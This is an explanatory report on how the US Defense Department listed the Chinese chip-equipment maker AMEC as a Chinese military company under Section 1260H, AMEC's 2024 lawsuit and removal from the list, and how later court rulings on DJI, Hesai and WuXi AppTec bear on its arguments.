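# AMEC's listing as a Chinese military company, its lawsuit and its removal

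## What AMEC makes and what the Section 1260H list does

Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. China (AMEC) is a Shanghai company that makes machines chip factories use to etch and coat silicon wafers. In January 2024, the US Defense Department put AMEC on its public list of "Chinese military companies". The list is usually called the Section 1260H list, after the provision of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021 that requires it. AMEC sued in August 2024, and the department removed it from the list that December, citing only "current information". The updated list of June 2026 does not include AMEC.

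To judge the case, readers need to know something about the company, the legal requirements for a listing in January 2024, and the effects of a listing. Some press accounts have misstated those effects.

### The company

Gerald Yin (Yin Zhiyao), AMEC's chairman and general manager, founded the company in 2004. China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026) traces AMEC to engineers who had worked at Lam Research and Applied Materials, two big American makers of chipmaking equipment.

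AMEC's main business is etching machines. A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it deposits a thin film on the wafer, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etcher cuts that pattern into the film underneath. Liquid chemicals can cut the film, but they also eat sideways under the pattern. So factories mostly use plasma, a gas broken up into ions and reactive fragments that strike the wafer from above and remove material almost straight down. In its annual report for 2025, AMEC (2026) describes two families of plasma etcher. Capacitively coupled machines drive high-energy ions into hard insulating materials to make deep holes and trenches. Inductively coupled machines use lower-energy ions, spread very evenly, on softer or thinner films.

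Etching matters more as chips shrink. The wavelength of a lithography machine's light limits how fine a line it can print. For logic chips at 14 nanometers and below, factories get around this limit by repeating deposition and etching steps to turn one printed line into several finer ones. In flash memory, where makers now stack more than 200 layers, etchers must cut holes 40 to 60 times as deep as they are wide. AMEC, citing the research firm Gartner, says etchers make up about 22 percent of the value of all wafer-processing equipment.

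By the end of June 2026, AMEC had developed 54 types of tool, including 26 plasma etchers, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). More than 8,800 of its process chambers, the sealed units in which etching or coating happens, were installed on over 220 production lines. The 60 percent in the headline is the share of equipment categories in which AMEC aims to offer a tool within five years. It is easy to mistake for a market share, especially as worded in TrendForce's *AMEC Targets 60% High-End Market Coverage Within Five Years* (2026).

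AMEC has over 170 customers, according to TrendForce, but names few of them. One is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, which uses AMEC's capacitively coupled etchers in volume production. CXMT is on the Section 1260H list. AMEC also reports selling etchers in volume to 3-nanometer production lines outside China, without naming the chipmakers. Its annual report identifies two other customers only as "Customer 2" and "Customer 3" because AMEC treats their identities as a trade secret. They are under common control, one of AMEC's directors sits on their boards, and they bought about RMB 535 million of goods and services in 2025.

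AMEC's revenue in 2025 was RMB 12.385 billion (about $1.8 billion), up 36.6 percent from 2024 and nearly double the 2023 figure. Etchers brought in about RMB 9.83 billion of that, according to TrendForce, and thin-film tools for chips RMB 506 million. AMEC (2026) reported revenue of RMB 6.69 billion for the first half of 2026, up 34.9 percent. Net profit quadrupled to RMB 2.83 billion, or RMB 1.12 billion excluding one-off items.

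AMEC is growing fast but is still a mid-sized firm. China Daily ranks it 13th among the world's chip-equipment makers by 2025 sales and ranks Naura, its state-backed Chinese rival, fifth. A few foreign companies hold most of the etching market, according to AMEC's annual report.

The Chinese state owns a large minority of it. The half-year report classes three of the ten biggest shareholders as state-owned:

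| Shareholder | End of 2025 | June 30, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shanghai Venture Capital | 14.93% | 13.64% |
| Xunxin (Shanghai) Investment | 10.94% | 8.26% |
| National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, phase II ("Big Fund II") | 3.69% | 2.97% |
| Total | 29.56% | 24.87% |

Xunxin and Big Fund II are related parties, so their holdings should probably be counted together. Yin held 0.63 percent in June 2026. The annual report marks its entries for a controlling shareholder and an ultimate controller "not applicable".

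### The listing test in January 2024

Under the law as it stood in January 2024, state shareholdings of this size were not enough to make AMEC a military company.

The statute requires the Secretary of Defense to identify Chinese military companies and publish their names every year until the end of 2030. Brunner and Weinstein (2021), in *Chinese Military-Civil Fusion and Section 1260H*, note that the Secretary may consult other agencies first but does not have to. In practice a deputy can make the decision, since the Deputy Secretary made the determination recorded in the June 2026 notice (Department of Defense, 2026).

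A company had to meet three conditions.

First, it had to operate "directly or indirectly" in the United States. In the January 2024 update, the Pentagon removed companies from the list for the first time. The three companies either lacked a US connection or had changed owners, according to Crowell & Moring's *DoD is Making its List, and Checking it Twice* (2024). AMEC's report for 2025 mentions a sales and support unit for the United States. Although the report covers a period a year or more after the listing, it suggests that AMEC would have had trouble denying any American presence.

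Second, it had to provide commercial services, manufacture, produce or export. Almost any industrial company does, and AMEC plainly does.

The third condition was a link to the military, which a company could have in either of two ways. One was to be owned by, controlled by or acting on behalf of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or another organization under the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. Ownership or control could be direct or indirect. A Shanghai investment company and a national chip fund are state entities, but nothing in AMEC's filings indicates that they are under the Central Military Commission.

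Recent summaries describe a broader test than the one that applied when AMEC was listed in January 2024. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies* (2026), for instance, includes companies merely "affiliated with" the named bodies, and counts certain non-military government bodies among them. That wording reflects amendments Congress passed later in 2024.

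The other way was to be a "military-civil fusion contributor" to China's defense industrial base. Military-civil fusion is the Chinese policy of putting civilian technology and industry at the service of the armed forces. The statute gave eight grounds, and one sufficed:

- knowingly receiving Chinese government or Communist Party assistance through science and technology efforts begun under the military industrial planning apparatus;
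- affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), including through research partnerships and projects;
- help, direction of its operations or guidance on policy from China's defense-industry regulator, the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND);
- status as a "defense enterprise" as China's State Council defines it;
- location in a military-civil fusion enterprise zone, affiliation with one, or government assistance through one;
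- a military production license;
- advertising on Chinese military procurement platforms;
- anything else the Secretary determines is appropriate.

Brunner and Weinstein expect courts to read the last ground more narrowly than its wording seems to allow, under the rule that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things of the same kind as the specific ones before it.

The first two grounds matter most for AMEC because the dispute came to center on an award it received from MIIT in 2019. In *Sweeping U.S. Lists Seek to Restrict Trade and Investment*, Jones and Chandler (2021) describe MIIT as a ministry that runs China's industrial planning, promotes communications technology and oversees SASTIND, which regulates the defense industry on its behalf. A manufacturer with a tie to MIIT might therefore be doing weapons work, or it might only have dealt with the ministry responsible for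 manufacturing. The statute did not define "affiliated", and Brunner and Weinstein warned in 2021 that the word had caused trouble in court.

That litigation concerned an older Pentagon list of "Communist Chinese military companies", under Section 1237 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999. AMEC was on it from January to June 2021. The older list's criteria were broader in one respect, because the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2005 had extended them to companies affiliated with any Chinese government ministry.

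### What a listing triggers

The listing had very few legal consequences when AMEC was added, because Section 1260H does not itself prohibit anything. WilmerHale describes the early list as a tool to "name and shame", which pushed American companies to reconsider dealings that were still legal.

The U.S. Code's *Person or entity of concern prohibition*, already in force since August 2022, bars listed companies from certain federal research awards and the Manufacturing USA program, though this probably matters little to a Shanghai toolmaker. Congress had also just passed Section 805 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, which restricts Pentagon purchasing, but its restrictions would not start for more than two years.

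Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon has been barred from entering into, renewing or extending contracts for goods, services or technology with a listed company or one under its control. From June 30, 2027, it will also be barred from signing contracts for goods or services that include goods or services a listed company has produced or developed.

The 2027 ban has an exception for components, and lawyers differ on how much the ban still covers. Crowell & Moring read the exception broadly. On their reading, the ban no longer applies once someone has built a listed company's part into a larger product, so it covers only cases where the Pentagon is buying the listed company's product as the end item. WilmerHale read it much the same way. In *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026) are more worried. They say the ban reaches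 into supply chains, and that the Pentagon's regulations, unpublished as of July 2026, will have to settle how far. The broad reading seems better because the exception covers components so explicitly.

Even the 2027 ban may have little practical effect on a company like AMEC. A chip made with an AMEC etcher is the chipmaker's product, so on a plain reading the ban would not cover it.

The lobbying restriction bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company if that company, its parent or its subsidiary has a contract with someone who lobbies for a listed firm. Defense contractors therefore have a strong reason to avoid lobbying firms with listed clients, and those lobbying firms have a strong reason to drop the clients. Kobes and colleagues date the prohibition from December 23, 2024, when the act containing it became law, while Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H “Chinese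 Military Companies” List* (2026) gives June 30, 2026. The contract clause implementing the prohibition took effect on June 29, 2026.

Congress has added restrictions on artificial intelligence products, 3D printers, computers and biotechnology from listed companies, but none of these restrictions is aimed at chipmaking tools.

### Three lists with different effects

Much of the confusion about AMEC comes from running together three lists that three departments keep for different purposes.

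| List | Department | Whom it restricts | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Section 1260H list | Defense | The Pentagon and its contractors | Limits on Pentagon contracts and purchases |
| Entity List | Commerce | Suppliers, including foreign ones handling goods under US export rules | A license requirement for sending those goods to a listed firm |
| Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies list | Treasury | US persons | A ban on buying or selling the firm's publicly traded securities |

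Being on one list does not automatically put a company on another. In 2021, Jones and Chandler compared the US government's lists aimed specifically at China's military and found that only 20 of the 86 named entities were on all of them, although the criteria were similar.

The Section 1260H list is still linked to restrictions on exports and investment. The Commerce Department separately restricts exports to "military end users" in China, and exporters must determine for themselves whether a customer is one. In December 2020 the department said that a company's presence on the old Section 1237 list was a "red flag" calling for extra checks. Kobes and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Section 1260H list. Morrison Foerster is slightly more cautious, noting that the department was referring to a predecessor list. A law for fiscal year 2026 also requires the President to report within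 two years on whether any company on the Section 1260H list qualifies for the Treasury list, which affects investors.

Morrison Foerster states that a Section 1260H listing does not by itself impose sanctions or prohibit commercial transactions, and that no rule tied to Section 1260H independently forbids exports to a listed company. Press reports are therefore wrong where they say that the listing itself barred US firms from trading with AMEC, or Americans from investing in it. An American parts supplier dealing with AMEC in the spring of 2024 had good reason to check more carefully whether it needed an export license, but any such requirement came from the Commerce Department's rules.

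The mistake about investors is understandable, because President Trump attached investment restrictions to the Section 1237 list by executive order in November 2020, two months before AMEC joined that list. Congress attached no such restrictions to the Section 1260H list.

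## How AMEC contested its listings and came off the list

AMEC's first listing was legally harsher than its second because it came with an investment ban. The Pentagon put AMEC on the Section 1237 list on January 14, 2021, the same day as the phone maker Xiaomi. According to JURIST's *Smartphone maker Xiaomi sues US over inclusion on list of Chinese military* (2021), President Trump's order barred Americans from buying a listed company's securities and gave them a year to sell those they held.

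### The 2021 petition

Xiaomi sued within weeks of being listed. GOWIN Semiconductor, another Chinese technology company on the list, filed its own complaint in May 2021 (European Sanctions, *GOWIN Semiconductor Corp. challenges CCMC listing*, 2021). AMEC instead petitioned the Pentagon. *AMEC Sues US Pentagon Over 'Chinese Military Company' Label* (Liao, 2024) reports that AMEC later said it had supplied "sufficient facts and evidence" and that the Pentagon had removed it from the list on June 3, 2021.

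AMEC's account leaves out that the Pentagon also removed every other company from the Section 1237 list. A notice in the Federal Register (2021), dated June 23 and published on June 28, records that the Secretary of Defense had withdrawn the designation from all of them. The law firm Porter Wright (2021) links the withdrawal to the executive order that replaced Trump's. The date AMEC gives, June 3, is also the day the Pentagon published its first Section 1260H list, according to another law firm, Pillsbury. AMEC would therefore have come off the old list that month even without a petition.

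The petition may still have helped, because the Pentagon also had to decide which companies to put on the new list. AMEC was not on that list, which is in alphabetical order and begins with "Aerospace CH UAV", whereas AMEC's full name starts with "Advanced". By then the new law had added the military-civil fusion grounds, which gave the Pentagon more ways to list a company like AMEC. The Pentagon gave no reasons for leaving companies off. The petition may have persuaded officials that AMEC did not belong on the list, or they may not yet have looked at it under the new test.

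### The 2024 listing and the lawsuit

On January 31, 2024, the Pentagon listed AMEC again, this time under Section 1260H. In the same update, it added the flash-memory maker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), the investment firm IDG Capital and part of Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars.

The listings seem to have come without warning. IDG Capital said nobody had consulted it or asked it for information, according to Bloomberg Law's *IDG Capital Works to Rebut US Claims Over China Military Ties* (2024). YMTC made the same complaint when it sued, Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Sues Pentagon Over Military Designation* (2025) reports.

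AMEC asked the Pentagon why it had been listed. Officials took months to answer, according to the trade journal AJOT's account of AMEC's complaint. AMEC also argued that it met none of the listing criteria and asked the Pentagon to remove it from the list, without success. On August 14, six and a half months after the listing, AMEC sued in the federal district court in Washington. It announced the suit two days later.

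AMEC said that its listing had no basis in fact or law. It accused the Pentagon of disregarding "incontrovertible evidence" that it was not a military company, according to Law360's *Advanced Micro-Fabrication Equipment Inc. China et al v. U.S. Department of Defense*. It also said that the Pentagon had denied it due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the government takes something away. AMEC asked the court to order the Pentagon to revoke the decision and take the company off the list, as Global Times' *Chinese firm sues US DOD for inclusion in groundless blacklist* (2024) reports.

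In its complaint, AMEC called the harm "serious and irreparable", according to Shen's *Chinese chip tool maker AMEC sues US defence department over ‘military company’*. Neither Shen's report nor AJOT's mentions a lost order, a lost supplier or a sum of money. AMEC's public statement focused on its reputation.

AMEC said it had "never been involved in any military-related activities", according to a statement quoted in ABS News Service's *Chinese Chip Equipment Maker AMEC Sues U.S. Over Military Blacklist* (2024). In its complaint, AMEC added that its leadership was predominantly American. Yin has a doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, and worked at Intel, Applied Materials and Lam Research, and AMEC's annual report for 2021 identified him as a US national. The leaders' nationality has some bearing on whether the Chinese military controls AMEC, but much less on whether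 AMEC has ties to MIIT, since a company run by Americans can take part in a ministry's programs as easily as any other.

Two of AMEC's reported customers were on the Section 1260H list when it sued, which is more awkward for the company. AJOT, using Bloomberg's supply-chain data, names the Chinese chipmaker SMIC as a customer, and Bloomberg's *China’s AMEC Dropped From Pentagon Blacklist After Suing US* (2024) names YMTC. But selling tools to a listed company is not one of the law's specific grounds for listing, and according to AMEC, the Pentagon did not rely on such sales.

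AMEC filed the suit days after the Financial Times reported that the Pentagon was planning to take Hesai off the list. Hesai had sued in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robocar Supplier Sues US to Dispute Alleged China Military Ties* (2024). The news may have encouraged AMEC, which did not immediately answer questions about the timing of its suit. The Pentagon declined to comment on the suit. Yin said at the time that the company was also still talking to the Pentagon to try to resolve the dispute.

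### The 2019 award

AMEC mainly argued that the Pentagon had almost no grounds for listing it. According to the complaint, when AMEC asked why it was on the list, the Pentagon "provided a single basis", an award AMEC had received from MIIT in 2019.

Neither AMEC's public statements nor the press reports on the complaint identify the award, and MIIT gives several kinds.

One possibility is the "Single Champion" title for leading manufacturers. The Guangdong Department of Industry and Information Technology (2020) passed on MIIT's call for a fifth batch of Single Champions and told local officials to look for candidates among holders of the ministry's "Little Giant" title for specialized smaller firms. Since there had already been four batches, the ministry was probably awarding the Single Champion title in 2019. This is only a guess, but a reasonable one, because the Pentagon has since cited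 both titles against other companies.

Another possibility is a place on one of MIIT's lists of model companies. One such list, the Chinese government's *2019 年工业强基工程重点产品、工艺“一条龙”应用计划示范企业、示范项目名单* (2020), names model companies and projects under a program to strengthen China's industrial base. Such a title reveals little about a company by itself. The list's section on sensors, for example, includes private sensor makers as well as research institutes of two state groups with large defense businesses, China Shipbuilding Industry Corporation and China Electronics Technology Group. The uses it gives for the sensors include cars, oil refining and the protection of cultural relics.

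The kind of award matters because it affects which of the law's grounds the award could support. A title for a large market share would show that MIIT thought well of AMEC as a manufacturer. An award that came with money or a place in a research project would be closer to the wording about research partnerships and government assistance. AMEC did receive state subsidies, which Shen reports rose by nearly 22 percent in 2023, to 124.4 million yuan ($17.4 million). It is a little puzzling that the Pentagon cited an award rather than these subsidies, although it would have had to show that the subsidies came through military planning.

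The date of the award is also a problem for the Pentagon. AMEC already had the award in June 2021, when the Pentagon left it off the first Section 1260H list. The award itself therefore does not explain why the Pentagon had changed its mind by January 2024, though officials may have learned of it late or come to read the law more broadly.

AMEC described what the Pentagon disclosed as "a single basis", but the Pentagon may have had other evidence. It relied partly on classified material against the drone maker DJI, and it later found new grounds against Hesai.

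### The removal

The Pentagon confirmed on December 17, 2024, that AMEC was coming off the list, according to Digitimes' *AMEC, IDG Capital removed from US military blacklist* (2024). The formal document, the Federal Register's *Notice of Removal of Designated Chinese Military Companies* (2024), is dated December 13 and was published on December 18. It covers IDG Capital Partners Co., Ltd. and AMEC. The Deputy Secretary of Defense had determined that both should come off the list "based on current information", and the notice gives no other explanation.

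Those four words allow several explanations. AMEC may have given the Pentagon facts that officials did not have in January. AMEC's circumstances may have changed, or officials may have reviewed the same evidence and found it too weak. IDG Capital welcomed its own removal as an "important correction and clarification", according to Bloomberg Law's *IDG Capital Dropped From Pentagon’s China List* (2024). The Pentagon did not call it a correction or concede that either company's listing had been a mistake.

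Investors were pleased, but less so by the end of the day. The news reached Shanghai on December 18, and reports of AMEC's share price that day differ because they caught it at different hours:

| Date | Event | Largest move during the day | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 16, 2024 | AMEC announces its lawsuit | −1.8% | −1% |
| December 18, 2024 | News of the removal | +5.8% | +1.78% |

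The closing figure for December comes from Global Times' *AMEC removed from Pentagon blacklist through legal approach* (2024) and the peak from Bloomberg. Bloomberg also reported that Shanghai stocks as a whole rose by as much as 1 percent that day, so part of AMEC's modest gain may have been unrelated to the Pentagon's decision.

AMEC at first played down the news. It confirmed the removal and said its daily operations were unaffected, according to a report reposted in moomoo's *中微公司回应从美国国防部CMC清单移除*. That is hard to reconcile with "serious and irreparable" harm, unless the harm was almost entirely to AMEC's reputation.

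It is unclear how the lawsuit formally ended. Law360's page for the case gives a filing date but no outcome, and the two linked articles cover the filing and the Pentagon's next update of the list. AMEC's announcement, in Yicai Global's *AMEC* (2024), refers to "four months of litigation and further arguments" but mentions neither a judgment nor a settlement. AMEC would surely have mentioned a court victory, so it most likely dropped the suit once it got what it had asked for, though no record of a dismissal was found. Mobile World Live reported that AMEC had won its lawsuit and credited the story to Bloomberg, but Bloomberg had reported only that the Pentagon dropped AMEC from the list after the company sued.

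### Did the lawsuit cause the removal?

Chinese accounts mostly treat the removal as a legal victory. AMEC said the removal showed the company's "determination and ability" to protect its rights. Cheng (2024) wrote in the China Daily article *Removal from US blacklist shows that suppression moves lack legitimacy* that AMEC and IDG Capital had "successfully challenged" the blacklist. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, told Global Times that the case was a positive sign that Chinese companies could defend themselves by legal means.

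On the American side, the Pentagon gave no explanation beyond its notice, and Bloomberg reported the lawsuit and then the removal without claiming that one led to the other. American lawyers who have fought similar cases think that suing can work. In *Litigators of the Week* (Todd, 2026), DJI's lawyer Derek Shaffer argues that forcing the Pentagon to justify a listing "can pay off", because the company learns what is behind it and can correct mistakes. Shaffer has an obvious interest in saying so, but his reasoning is plausible. AMEC had waited months to be told of one award, and a lawsuit presses the government to produce the rest of its case.

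IDG Capital's removal casts doubt on whether AMEC got off the list because of its lawsuit. IDG was added in the same update as AMEC and removed in the same sentence of the same notice, apparently without suing. In February 2024 it had said it would seek "clarification and redress". Bloomberg and Global Times covered both removals but mention a lawsuit only by AMEC. A company could evidently get off the list that December by talking to the Pentagon, which AMEC was also doing.

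Hesai's case at first suggests the opposite. The Pentagon took Hesai off the list in 2024 while its suit was under way, and Hesai's lawyer James Tysse told Todd that it did so in response to arguments the company had made in court. Hours later the Pentagon put Hesai back on new grounds. If Tysse is right, a lawsuit can make the Pentagon abandon a weak reason for a listing, but officials can still look for a better one.

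Xiaomi got off the older list in 2021 after a court sided with it, as AJOT notes. But DJI and YMTC, which sued over their Section 1260H listings, have fared no better than Hesai. The Pentagon had listed DJI repeatedly, as Judge Garcia (2026) noted in the appeal court's opinion. DJI won a partial victory in that court but was still on the list in August 2026. YMTC sued in December 2025, after the Pentagon had listed it a second time. The Pentagon contested the suit, telling the court in May 2026 that it had "substantial" evidence because YMTC's products have military applications, according to Law360's *Yangtze Memory Technologies Company, Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense et al*.

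| Company | Lawsuit | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMEC | August 2024 | Removed December 2024; still off the list in June 2026 |
| IDG Capital | None reported | Removed December 2024 |
| Hesai | May 2024 | Removed and relisted within hours in 2024; still listed in August 2026 |
| DJI | 2024 | Still listed in August 2026 |
| YMTC | December 2025 | Relisted January 2025; Pentagon defending the listing in May 2026 |

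Five companies are too few to prove much, but they do rule out the simplest version of the Chinese account, in which the Pentagon gives way whenever a company sues. Whether the Pentagon thought it had a case worth defending seems to have mattered more. It found new grounds against Hesai within hours, but it had disclosed one award from five years earlier against AMEC and did not put that company back on the list.

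The timing suggests that the lawsuit played a somewhat larger role. Removals are rare, and the Pentagon often makes them when it updates the whole list. Its next update came in January 2025, less than three weeks after the notice about AMEC, and removed six other entities, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Updated List*. The Pentagon could have waited until then to remove AMEC and IDG Capital. A deadline in AMEC's case would explain why it didn't, since government lawyers would rather drop a weak listing than defend it in writing. IDG Capital might then have benefited from a review prompted by AMEC's suit. No document shows that this happened. Still, the most likely explanation is that the Pentagon had little evidence to support AMEC's listing and the lawsuit made it address that weakness sooner.

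## Whether AMEC's arguments would succeed in court now

No judge seems to have ruled on AMEC's arguments, but courts in Washington have since ruled on nearly the same arguments from other Chinese companies, most importantly in three decisions between August 7 and August 18, 2026. Those decisions suggest that AMEC would probably have won at least part of its case if the Pentagon had tried to defend the January 2024 listing on the basis of one award. A new listing would be harder to fight, because Congress has since widened the law in ways that fit AMEC. Even if AMEC won in court, it might stay on the list.

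### The Xiaomi precedent

When AMEC sued, the obvious precedent was Xiaomi's challenge to its own Section 1237 listing. On March 12, 2021, a federal district judge in Washington sided with Xiaomi under the Administrative Procedure Act, the US law under which courts set aside agency decisions that are unexplained, unsupported by evidence or contrary to law.

Judges still cite it. Chief Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did so in *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a case brought by a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for others. He cited it once for the principle that judges must check an agency's reasoning even on national security matters, and once for its remark that the Pentagon's errors "do not inspire confidence".

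AMEC could expect a judge to examine the Pentagon's evidence. But Xiaomi's win did not settle whether an MIIT award makes a company a military-civil fusion contributor, because Section 1237, the law Xiaomi was listed under, had no such category. One district judge's ruling also does not bind other district judges.

The standard of review favors the Pentagon as well. A court asks only whether the record contains evidence that a reasonable person might accept as adequate. *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026) repeats the Supreme Court's remark that this threshold is "not high".

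### The 2024 amendments

Just after AMEC's removal, on December 23, 2024, an amended Section 1260H took effect, as Garcia (2026) notes in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*. Several of the changes would matter to AMEC:

- The definition of a contributor now covers companies that the Chinese government has selected or designated as a "Single Champion".
- The Pentagon can now list a company for being "affiliated with" MIIT, the defense-industry regulator SASTIND or the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which manages the central government's companies. It no longer has to show that such a company is a contributor. The law defines affiliation as "close formal or informal association".
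- The Pentagon must publish its justification for each listing.
- If a listing rests on classified information, the government may show it to the judge privately.

The third change would have spared AMEC months of waiting to learn about the award, but the published reasons are short. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies*, which contains the June 2026 list, gives one or two sentences of reasons for most companies.

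At least 19 of those entries cite a "Single Champion" or "Little Giant" title. The Pentagon usually cites other grounds too, such as an affiliation with the PLA, but it lists two companies for their titles alone. They are the drone maker Autel Robotics, a "Little Giant", and the solar manufacturer JA Solar, which holds both titles. Their listings are the closest parallels to what AMEC says happened to it.

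The "Little Giant" cases may be open to challenge. The appeals court's summary of the amendments mentions only "Single Champion". For "Little Giants", the Pentagon uses broader wording about state help "in furtherance of Chinese military industrial planning objectives", and a company could argue that the title does not fit that wording.

AMEC's absence from the June 2026 list is slightly surprising if its award was the "Single Champion" title, since that title is now an easy ground for listing. Perhaps the award was something else, or the Pentagon does not list every company that holds the title.

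### Whether an award counts as state assistance

The DJI ruling of August 14, 2026, is the closest to AMEC's case on this question, and it mostly helps the Pentagon. The unclassified evidence against DJI was also a title from a civilian ministry-level body. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had recognized DJI as a "National Enterprise Technology Center".

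The Pentagon reasoned that the commission is part of the military industrial planning apparatus because it does economic planning for a defense mobilization body and is connected to the Central Military Commission. Companies with the title get tax breaks, cash subsidies and money from state funds, so DJI, which had the title, was receiving assistance.

DJI disputed only the claim that it was receiving the benefits. The Pentagon's source was a news article, which DJI said did not show this, but the appeals court disagreed. According to the article, a company with the title "enjoys" the benefits, including cash subsidies of up to 5 million to 15 million yuan. The article also described at length other subsidies that DJI had applied for and received, and the court found it reasonable to infer that DJI was collecting the title's benefits too. DJI's lawyers wrote in their brief that the company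 had never received anything through the title, but the court gave no weight to their unsupported assertion.

The same article counted 1,636 holders of the title. If a title that common can support a finding of assistance, AMEC cannot win by saying that an award is too trivial to matter. It would have to argue about the details:

- **Money.** The Pentagon had a source on what DJI's title was worth. It would need one for AMEC's award, which may have come with no money at all.
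- **Age.** The court noted that nothing in the record put a time limit on DJI's title or its benefits. AMEC's award was at least four years old when the Pentagon listed the company, and the law then covered companies "receiving" assistance.
- **The awarding body.** DJI did not contest the description of the planning commission. AMEC could contest whether MIIT belongs to the military planning apparatus, though MIIT's oversight of SASTIND makes that an uphill argument.

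Pointing to other winners of the award would probably not help AMEC. DJI complained that the Pentagon had left out Nokia Bell, Volkswagen and Nissan, which it said had won the same award and made products with military uses. The court answered that the Pentagon had never taken a position on those companies and did not have to investigate every similar firm before listing one.

### Whether the award shows that AMEC "contributes"

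DJI won on another point. The statute covers a "military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base". Both sides in the case read this as requiring one finding that the company meets one of the specific grounds, such as state assistance, and another that it contributes to China's defense industrial base.

The Pentagon's report on DJI had a section on contribution, but the department blacked out everything except the heading in the public version. The district judge upheld the finding anyway, relying on arguments by the Pentagon's lawyers and on facts from other parts of the report. The appeals court held that he could not do that. Under the *Chenery* rule, named after a 1940s Supreme Court case, a court can uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency gave. The appeals court sent the case back so that the district judge could consider the classified reasons.

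The lower court had relied only on the unclassified record. Xiao (2026) mistakenly writes in *禾赛、大疆诉美涉军企业清单案迎来新进展*, a Chinese news report on the rulings, that the court had erred by relying only on classified documents.

This is probably AMEC's best argument on the evidence. An MIIT award would not by itself show that AMEC's products helped China's defense industry. The Pentagon could try to support the listing with AMEC's reported sales to SMIC and YMTC, since equipping their factories could plausibly count as contributing to the defense industrial base. But if the award was the Pentagon's only basis for the listing, as AMEC says, government lawyers could not have added those sales as a reason once the case was in court.

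The argument has two weak points. The Pentagon may have had classified reasons that AMEC never saw. Also, the appeals court only assumed that contribution is a separate requirement, because neither side disputed it. A later court could decide that any company meeting one of the specific grounds is automatically a contributor. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected that reading in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. U.S. Department of Defense*, but the appeals court has not yet decided the question.

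### Due process

AMEC's constitutional argument looks much stronger now than it did in 2024. Section 1260H does not expressly require the Pentagon to warn a company before listing it, but on August 18, 2026, the appeals court held in Hesai's case that the Constitution requires such a warning.

A company first has to show that the government has taken away something the Constitution protects. To do that, it must prove what lawyers call "stigma-plus", which is a damaged reputation plus one of two further injuries. One is the loss of a legal right, such as the right to compete for government contracts. The other is a stigma so severe that it broadly shuts the company out of its trade.

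Hesai made the first argument. Nobody disputed that the label "Chinese military company" hurts a firm's reputation. Federal law also bars listed firms from contracts with the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security and from certain Energy Department support. The Pentagon objected that Hesai had not named any contract or grant it wanted, but the court said the exclusion itself was the injury.

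The court then took the required procedure from its older cases on foreign terrorist organizations. Before a listing becomes final, the Pentagon must notify the company, give it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. It can postpone these steps only for a specific reason, and a general appeal to national security is not enough. The Pentagon suggested that companies might use a warning to hide their ties to the Chinese state, but it did not explain how Hesai, a publicly traded company that was already on the list, would do so. Hesai did not have to prove that a chance to respond would have changed the result.

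DJI had lost on due process four days earlier, in an opinion by the same judge. The outcome differed because DJI's lawyers relied only on the second kind of injury, and DJI was plainly still in business. Garcia cites testimony that it held 90 percent of the global consumer drone market. DJI had lost some large customers, and several states had banned their agencies from using its drones, but the court found that this fell far short of shutting DJI out of its trade. DJI had also mentioned that it could not contract with the Pentagon, but it did not develop this into an argument, so the court treated the point as forfeited.

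A court would follow Hesai in AMEC's case. AMEC could not claim that the listing had shut it out of its trade, because its revenue kept growing afterward. Its argument about the procedure itself looks strong, since it apparently got no warning.

The Pentagon would have two arguments against AMEC that it lacked against Hesai. First, AMEC was new to the Section 1260H list in January 2024, so the concern about tipping off a company carries a little more weight. Second, the court did not decide what happens if a company has no interest in the opportunities it has lost, or if they are too remote from its business. The Pentagon could argue that this describes AMEC, because Homeland Security is unlikely to buy plasma etchers and the ban on Pentagon contracts had not yet begun in 2024. AMEC would probably still win, because the court put so much weight on the exclusion itself.

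The Pentagon does not seem to have changed its procedure before the ruling. When it published the June 2026 list, it invited companies to request reconsideration afterward, which is too late under the Hesai decision. Garcia says the failure to give Hesai advance process "may already have recurred" in that list.

### Misread evidence and the WuXi AppTec injunction

AMEC also accused the Pentagon of disregarding "incontrovertible evidence". Courts are reluctant to reweigh evidence, but they will step in when an agency has misread its own sources, as happened with WuXi AppTec.

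On August 7, 2026, Boasberg barred the Pentagon from enforcing or giving effect to WuXi's June listing while the case continues. He found that each of the Pentagon's three grounds for the listing probably rested on a misreading.

The first was that SASAC indirectly owned part of WuXi, through a fund belonging to the state aircraft maker AVIC. The Pentagon's report put the fund's stake in WuXi at 5.32 percent, but the report's sources showed that WuXi shares made up 5.32 percent of the fund's portfolio. By WuXi's calculation, the fund had held about $200,000 of its shares, or roughly 0.001 percent of the company.

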